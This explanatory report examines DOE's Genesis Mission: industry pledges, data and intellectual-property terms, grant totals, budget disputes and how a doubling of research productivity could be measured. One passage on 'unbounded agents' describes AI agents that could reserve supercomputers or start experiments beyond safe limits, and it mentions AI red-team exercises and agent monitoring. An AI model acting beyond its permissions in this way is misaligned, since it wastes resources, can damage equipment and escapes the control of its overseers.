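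The Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE launched in February 2026, has working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics, and helps members find partners for grant applications. It is separate from the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which builds software. In July, the Genesis consortium had 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies as members, in addition to the national laboratories and five nuclear weapons sites. Gil told Wilkinson in November that it had grown to around 70 participating organisations.

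Members' pledges have grown faster. The Department of Energy (2026) announced pledges of more than $800 million in July, and by October 11 partners had promised $2.4 billion. NVIDIA pledged $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). These three pledges make up about 70% of the total, which reached $2.5 billion in November.

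Very little of this seems to be cash. Companies have mainly pledged computing time, access to AI models, and tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure and bill for use of their models. In July, DOE mentioned some direct funding but gave no amount. The credits save money for laboratories that would otherwise have to pay for these services, and the Model Access Gateway could hardly work without them, but laboratories can't use them to pay technicians or buy microscopes. If companies valued the credits at list price, which includes a profit margin, providing them costs less than the headline figure. DOE does not seem to have said how it calculated the total, how many years it covers, or how much researchers have used.

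The companies have commercial reasons to be generous. Scientists who build their workflows around one supplier's model or chips may keep paying for them after the credits run out, and suppliers can learn how their products perform on difficult problems.

None of the original 24 seems to have announced that it was leaving. Anthropic and Google were still contributing in October, though Wilkinson does not give amounts for them. The clearest change is to Oracle's role in Lux, AMD's new machine. Lux was to use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). DOE's March 2026 slides named only AMD as the partner for Lux, and Oak Ridge's current description doesn't mention Oracle either. Neither source gives a reason, so Oracle may still have a smaller role. It remains a partner in Equinox and Solstice.

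### Who owns the results, and who can use the data?

If the NLR chemist finds a better catalyst, the recipe may have come from a company's model that used taxpayer-funded data, and a robot at a national laboratory may have made the catalyst. US courts accept only humans as inventors, so a patent would depend on how much she and her colleagues had contributed. The order leaves the ownership rules to Wright. In March, DOE's slides showed a team in the models consortium that was to draft intellectual property terms for "lightweight agreements" between companies and laboratories. DOE does not appear to have published general terms since then.

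When a researcher sends federal laboratory data to a commercial model, the company's computers may process it, and only a contract can stop the company from keeping the data or training its next model on it. The terms of the Model Access Gateway matter to scientists with unpublished results but do not seem to be public.

DOE has said more about protecting sensitive data on its own machines. Lux has the same security level as Frontier, which permits export-controlled data. Oak Ridge plans to add the stricter controls needed for health records and technology covered by arms-export rules.

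DOE has responded to the risk of depending on particular companies in three ways. In December 2025, it said that products for the Mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not be tied to one maker's hardware. It built the Platform's connections on open protocols so that researchers can replace one model or tool with another. In August, the Department of Energy (2026) began an initiative to produce open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with the AI company Arcee.

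These measures are sensible. An open-weight model also helps science because researchers can repeat an experiment years later with exactly the same version, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. But DOE was still asking for training data for Genesis-Science-1 in August. Hardware is also harder to replace than software, and all the new machines described above use chips from NVIDIA or AMD, the two largest donors.

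### Unbounded agents and stolen models

At the December 2025 hearing, members of the House science committee asked Gil about agents without firm limits and adversaries who might reverse-engineer the Mission's models. Both risks follow from the platform's design. An agent that can reserve a supercomputer and start an experiment could waste expensive time or damage equipment. A rival could steal a model outright, or query it often enough to train an imitation.

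Gil replied that DOE would do "a tremendous amount to protect what we're creating", but that success depended on the country's ability to "execute and run faster". He had also said that the only way he could see the Mission failing was if it moved too slowly. Speed partly protects against theft, because a stolen model loses value once its owner has a better one. But it doesn't limit agents, and pressure to move quickly could make people less careful about what they allow agents to do.

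Gil gave more detail two months later, when he told FedScoop that DOE had included attack and defence exercises "from day one". One team uses AI to attack the department's systems, another uses AI to defend them, and both learn from the result. These exercises are a good way to find weaknesses that an intruder could exploit, but it is less clear that they test whether an agent with permission to be on the system will do something harmful by mistake.

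DOE's March slides included some protections against that. The American Science Cloud's design has access controls, sealed-off areas for sensitive work, and monitoring and control of agents. The models consortium has a team for safety and security. In March, when the order's plan for protecting datasets was due, a group of experts from across the department was still writing the plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. DOE does not seem to have published the finished plan, the results of its simulated attacks, or a list of actions agents may take without human approval.

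Gil expects some of the Mission's models to be classified and others open-weight. DOE can restrict a classified model to approved users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It can't recall an open-weight model, so it has to find any sensitive knowledge in the model before releasing it.

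## What has been funded, and does it match the promise?

Between December 2025 and October 2026, DOE announced about $730 million in awards for the Genesis Mission, some of it spread over three years. That is less than a tenth of what Congress gave DOE's Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research, for fiscal year 2026. DOE has promised to double the productivity of all American science and engineering by about 2035.

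### The challenges

The 26 national challenges range from particle physics to building permits. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, summarised them all. Four examples show how different they are:

- "Delivering Nuclear Energy that is Faster, Safer, Cheaper" would use AI to help people design, license, build and run reactors. The aim is to do this at least twice as fast and to cut operating costs by more than half.
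- "Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy" aims for planning and operating decisions 20 to 100 times faster, and for electricity at least 10% better in cost and reliability.
- "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality" would link prediction, synthesis and measurement, so that chemists could start from the properties they want and work back to a material.
- "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" would train models on particle collisions, nuclear decays and surveys of the sky together.

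Few of the challenges have numerical targets like those for reactors and the grid. In IFP's summaries, the only other percentage target is a 50% cut in the time nuclear facilities spend on planning and documentation. Another challenge is to shorten the response to a nuclear threat from days to hours.

IFP also found that DOE had drawn the list largely from projects already under way at the laboratories. That let the work start quickly, but it makes the Mission's own contribution hard to isolate. For instance, DOE's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* also lists the reactor targets as the goals of PROMETHEUS, a project in the department's existing reactor programme.

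IFP mainly advised DOE to choose fewer challenges and to decide whether the challenges or the Platform should come first. A model for cleaning up nuclear sites needs records and expertise from one or two laboratories, while a general tool for materials scientists needs equipment and data from many. IFP doubted that DOE could do both well without more money. It also wanted DOE to concentrate on basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the grid, because companies already lead in building AI tools for science.

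DOE instead now lists 33 challenges. Starting broadly is defensible because nobody yet knows which fields AI will help most, and small grants are a cheap way to find out. But this only works if DOE later drops the weaker projects. IFP expects that to be politically difficult because each laboratory has members of Congress who will defend its share.

### Following the grants

On 10 December 2025, DOE announced the first funding, more than $320 million, largely for the laboratories, to begin building the Platform. Zhang reports that $30 million of it went to Argonne for the models consortium. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the funds came from the 2025 tax law and other appropriations. That law is the clearest source of new money. IFP puts the law's contribution at $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million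 for the nuclear weapons agency. The Mission also draws on DOE's regular budget and on money that laboratories set aside for their own research ideas.

In March 2026 DOE invited proposals for a further $293 million. Phase I awards would provide $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to the department. The call listed six participating offices, including those for nuclear energy, electricity, and oil, gas and geothermal power. Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals, which Gil told Axios was about two and a half times the department's next largest response.

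DOE chose 278 of them on 22 July, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Many more companies are partners, 157 in all, alongside 142 universities. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. That is four times the maximum for a Phase II award, and DOE's announcement does not explain the difference.

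On 8 October DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more in Phase I. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a "digital twin", or detailed computer model, of its SPARC fusion machine. A team led by the University of California San Diego plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger, and Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

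### Do the totals add up?

DOE says its first-year group has 297 projects, but 278 plus 18 is 296. DOE may have added or split a project between the two announcements.

The funding figures are hard to reconcile. Gil said in July that DOE was putting more than $250 million into the research awards, according to AIP's *White House science vision puts individuals before institutions* (2026). Adding October's $159 million brings the total to at least $409 million, well over the $293 million on offer.

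DOE most likely counted several years of spending in one figure and a single year in the other. If all the July projects except the $60 million one were Phase I awards, they would have cost about $190 million, an average of $686,000 each, which is within the advertised range. The nuclear project and the 12 Phase II awards come to $219 million over three years, or $73 million a year. The first-year total, including up to $4.5 million for October's six small awards, would then be about $267 million, which fits within $293 million. DOE does not seem to have published a breakdown that would confirm this. If this explanation is right, about $146 million of the announced total depends on budgets that Congress has not yet passed.

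These figures are also for projects selected, and DOE may have paid out much less so far. DOE warned in its July announcement that selection was "not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding", and that the department could still cancel during negotiations.

### The $5 billion from other agencies

Kratsios announced in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Mission, as reported in E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. Wilkinson puts the number at around 15 agencies. The $5 billion is about seven times what DOE has awarded, but no agency-by-agency breakdown seems to be public.

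The largest known share comes from the Defense Department, which said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, according to AIP. NASA's administrator estimated his agency's share at more than $100 million over the next few years. Together these pledges add up to about $1.6 billion, or a third of the total. Most of that was fiscal 2027 money, which Congress had not yet approved when the Pentagon promised it.

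Very little of the $5 billion is likely to be new money. The order gave agencies no extra funds, so they can contribute only what they already have or hope to receive. E&E News describes the commitments as a way of "steering research dollars toward AI-powered projects". Redirecting money this way could still be worthwhile, but relabeling AI projects that agencies were already planning would add nothing to American research.

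### What Congress has refused

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum at DOE. The office would oversee the Mission and pay for new supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The request would also cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes the $1.2 billion as reallocated from the Office of Science, and gives these figures:

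| Programme ($ million) | 2026 budget | 2027 request | Change | House bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic energy sciences | 2,678 | 2,146 | −20% | 2,780 |
| Biological and environmental research | 854 | 396 | −54% | 800 |
| High energy physics | 1,235 | 1,120 | −9% | 1,260 |
| Nuclear physics | 866 | 791 | −9% | 870 |
| Fusion energy sciences | 806 | 755 | −6% | 800 |
| Advanced computing | 1,116 | 1,104 | −1% | 1,180 |
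| Office of Science, total | 8,250 | 7,139 | −13% | 8,530 |
| AI and quantum office | 0 | 1,200 | New | 0 |

House appropriators gave the new office nothing and raised the Office of Science's budget. In November, Senate appropriators also turned down the $1.2 billion. Their draft would cap Genesis spending across three DOE offices at roughly $467.8 million, according to Wilkinson. The cap would also protect other research in those offices.

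Neither version is law. In early December DOE was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap measure that expires at midnight on 11 December. If Congress does not agree on a full budget or extend the stopgap by then, much of the government will begin to shut down.

### Is the Mission taking money from other science?

Scientists began to worry about this when DOE reorganised in November 2025. An anonymous observer of the department told Cho, a reporter for *Science*, "We can't abandon the rest of science." Cho wrote that the new AI and fusion offices might be carved out of the Office of Science. In its spring 2026 budget request, the White House proposed almost exactly that for AI.

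Democrats have made the same objection in Congress. In December 2025, Representative Deborah Ross raised the effect of science cuts on the Mission. At a House Science Committee hearing in June, Representative Bill Foster accused Wright of imposing a "Genesis tax" on DOE's other research (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, called the Mission a "Band-Aid on a giant gash".

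Wright replied to Foster that the Mission takes nothing from the Office of Science's research, because the Mission's AI tools are useful in every field. In November, Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds when he spoke to Zhang. Wright is correct that a physicist and a chemist can both benefit from the same AI model. But money that DOE spends on that model can't also go to a new detector, so his answer does not address Foster's point.

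DOE's own figures support Foster, at least on the direction in which money moved. The Office of Science's spending on AI rose from $274 million in fiscal 2025 to $373 million in fiscal 2026, an increase of $99 million, while the office's whole budget rose by only $10 million. Unless DOE relabelled existing projects as AI, about $89 million must have come from other work. This "tax" was small, at roughly 1% of the office's budget, but the 2027 request would have made it much larger.

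Gil's one good counterargument is that the 2027 request for all the offices he oversees was $8.38 billion, slightly more than the $8.26 billion they received in 2026. On that view, the administration was moving money within science, as governments normally do. But DOE's purchase of a supercomputer does not restore funding to biologists whose programme loses half its budget.

Nuclear physicists have made the most specific complaint. Their petition, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, says DOE told researchers to expect cuts of about a third to most research budgets in fiscal 2026, even though Congress had funded the field well. It blames the cuts on DOE's decision to prioritize running its large facilities and on the lack of a separate appropriation for Genesis.

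Genesis appears to have been the smaller cause of the cut. *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026), a set of slides by the DOE official in charge of physics research, puts research at 23% of the $866 million nuclear physics budget, or about $199 million. A one-third cut would amount to between $66 million and $100 million, depending on whether the 23% was calculated before or after the cut. DOE's recorded AI spending in nuclear physics rose by only $14 million. Genesis could have cost more if the department left some of its contributions out of that figure, but the cost would have to be several times higher to explain most of the cut.

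Particle physicists had similar fears in March, when DOE merged their programme with nuclear physics (*Science*, *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers*, 2026). The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) warned that scientists applying to the Office of Science would face stiffer competition for grants. Researchers can apply for Genesis money instead, but DOE turned down about 17 of every 18 proposals in July.

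The Mission also needs people and computers. Because the order relies on existing resources, CSIS expected it to leave some people worse off, including scientists whose computer time goes to someone else. Its analysts noted that budget cuts and departures had already strained the staff the Mission depends on, and that AI specialists can earn far more in industry.

### Cuts that could hurt the Mission itself

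Some of the proposed cuts would have removed data that the Mission needs. At the June hearing Wright defended the 54% cut to biological and environmental research as moving money to "where it will make the most impact", and promised that Genesis would greatly improve hurricane tracking. But the same request would have cut Earth and environmental modelling by 76% and closed DOE's Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, according to AIP. One of the Mission's 26 challenges is to predict the country's water supply with models trained on atmospheric and ground observations. Scientists need new measurements to check such forecasts, even if better AI can extract more from old ones.

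The proposed 20% cut to basic energy sciences raises the same problem, because that programme funds the X-ray and neutron sources that produce much of DOE's data on materials. IFP considers such datasets one of the government's clearest strengths in AI. It also warned DOE not to put everything into the Mission, since some fields still lack the data or instruments AI would need.

Cuts outside DOE matter too, because the Mission's goal covers the whole country's science. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) compares the Mission's spring funding with a proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators later backed cuts of 20% to the foundation and 17% to NASA's science programmes, while Senate appropriators proposed modest increases for both. Wright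 does not control those budgets, and the Mission didn't cause the proposed cuts, but they could easily take more money from American science than the Mission's grants add.

### What would doubling mean?

Research productivity is output divided by input. To double in ten years at a steady rate, it would have to grow about 7.2% a year, since 1.072^10 ≈ 2. After five years it would be about 41% higher than at the start.

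CSIS analysts write that research productivity has stalled around the world, with spending and the number of researchers rising faster than discoveries. This makes it harder to double American research productivity. If it would otherwise fall by 2% a year, for example, AI would have to add about 9.4% a year to double it in ten years.

Because productivity is output divided by input, it can also rise when output falls. If the government halved research spending and lost only a quarter of the results, productivity would rise by 50%. A fair test therefore needs to track total output as well.

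Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supports the Mission, asked Wright in June how DOE would measure the doubling. Wright called the goal "a reasonable estimate of what could be achievable". He suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether the country was getting $2 trillion worth of research a year for $1 trillion.

Neither suggestion would work well as it stands. Drug companies and the National Institutes of Health do most of the country's drug research, and DOE's biotechnology challenge is about fuels, chemicals and other industrial products. The deeper problem is with the $2 trillion comparison, which depends on what this year's discoveries would have cost without AI, and nobody can observe that. Even if national productivity did double, DOE would struggle to show that it deserved the credit, because the Mission's awards are tiny beside $1 trillion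 a year and scientists are also adopting commercial AI on their own.

DOE does not seem to have published a metric, a baseline year or a method. It could measure particular tasks each year, such as how long a laboratory takes to find and verify a new catalyst, or how many hours engineers spend on a grid study. This would be better than counting papers, which would be easy but misleading because AI also makes papers quicker to write. DOE could also compare the projects it funded with proposals it narrowly rejected, which would help separate the effect of the grants from the general progress of AI.

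CSIS wants evaluators to look at institutions as well as discoveries. Its tests include whether scientists close to the research help set the goals, whether universities and small firms take part, and whether DOE can move money away from models that fail. The July awards did well on participation, with 342 institutions involved. DOE's record on scientific advice is weaker. It has replaced six specialist advisory committees with one for the whole Office of Science. When Foster asked how DOE would now choose between competing approaches to fusion, Wright said the department probably hears from more voices on the subject, and Foster replied that he could see "no process".

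### Results and plans

Most of what DOE has announced so far is work that teams intend to do. In October, it described what each Phase II team "will" build or develop. Gil said in the same announcement that those teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but DOE gave no findings to support this. The $1 billion partnership with Japan that Axios reported in June is an agreement to share information rather than a discovery.

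The best-known successes of AI in science came before the Mission or from outside it. CSIS mentions a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. DOE can claim indirect credit for AlphaFold because DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, which began at Brookhaven National Laboratory. These examples show that the Mission's methods can work, but they are not evidence that the Mission has sped up research.

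As of early December 2026, the July and October awards do not seem to have produced any published scientific results. It is too early to count this as a failure, because the July teams have had less than five months and many experiments take longer. The December 2025 awards have had a year, but they mainly funded building the Platform, and their visible product is software.

DOE may have to judge the first projects before it has much evidence about them. Phase I teams that want one of the larger Phase II awards must apply by 17 December 2026, about five months after DOE selected most of them for nine months of work.
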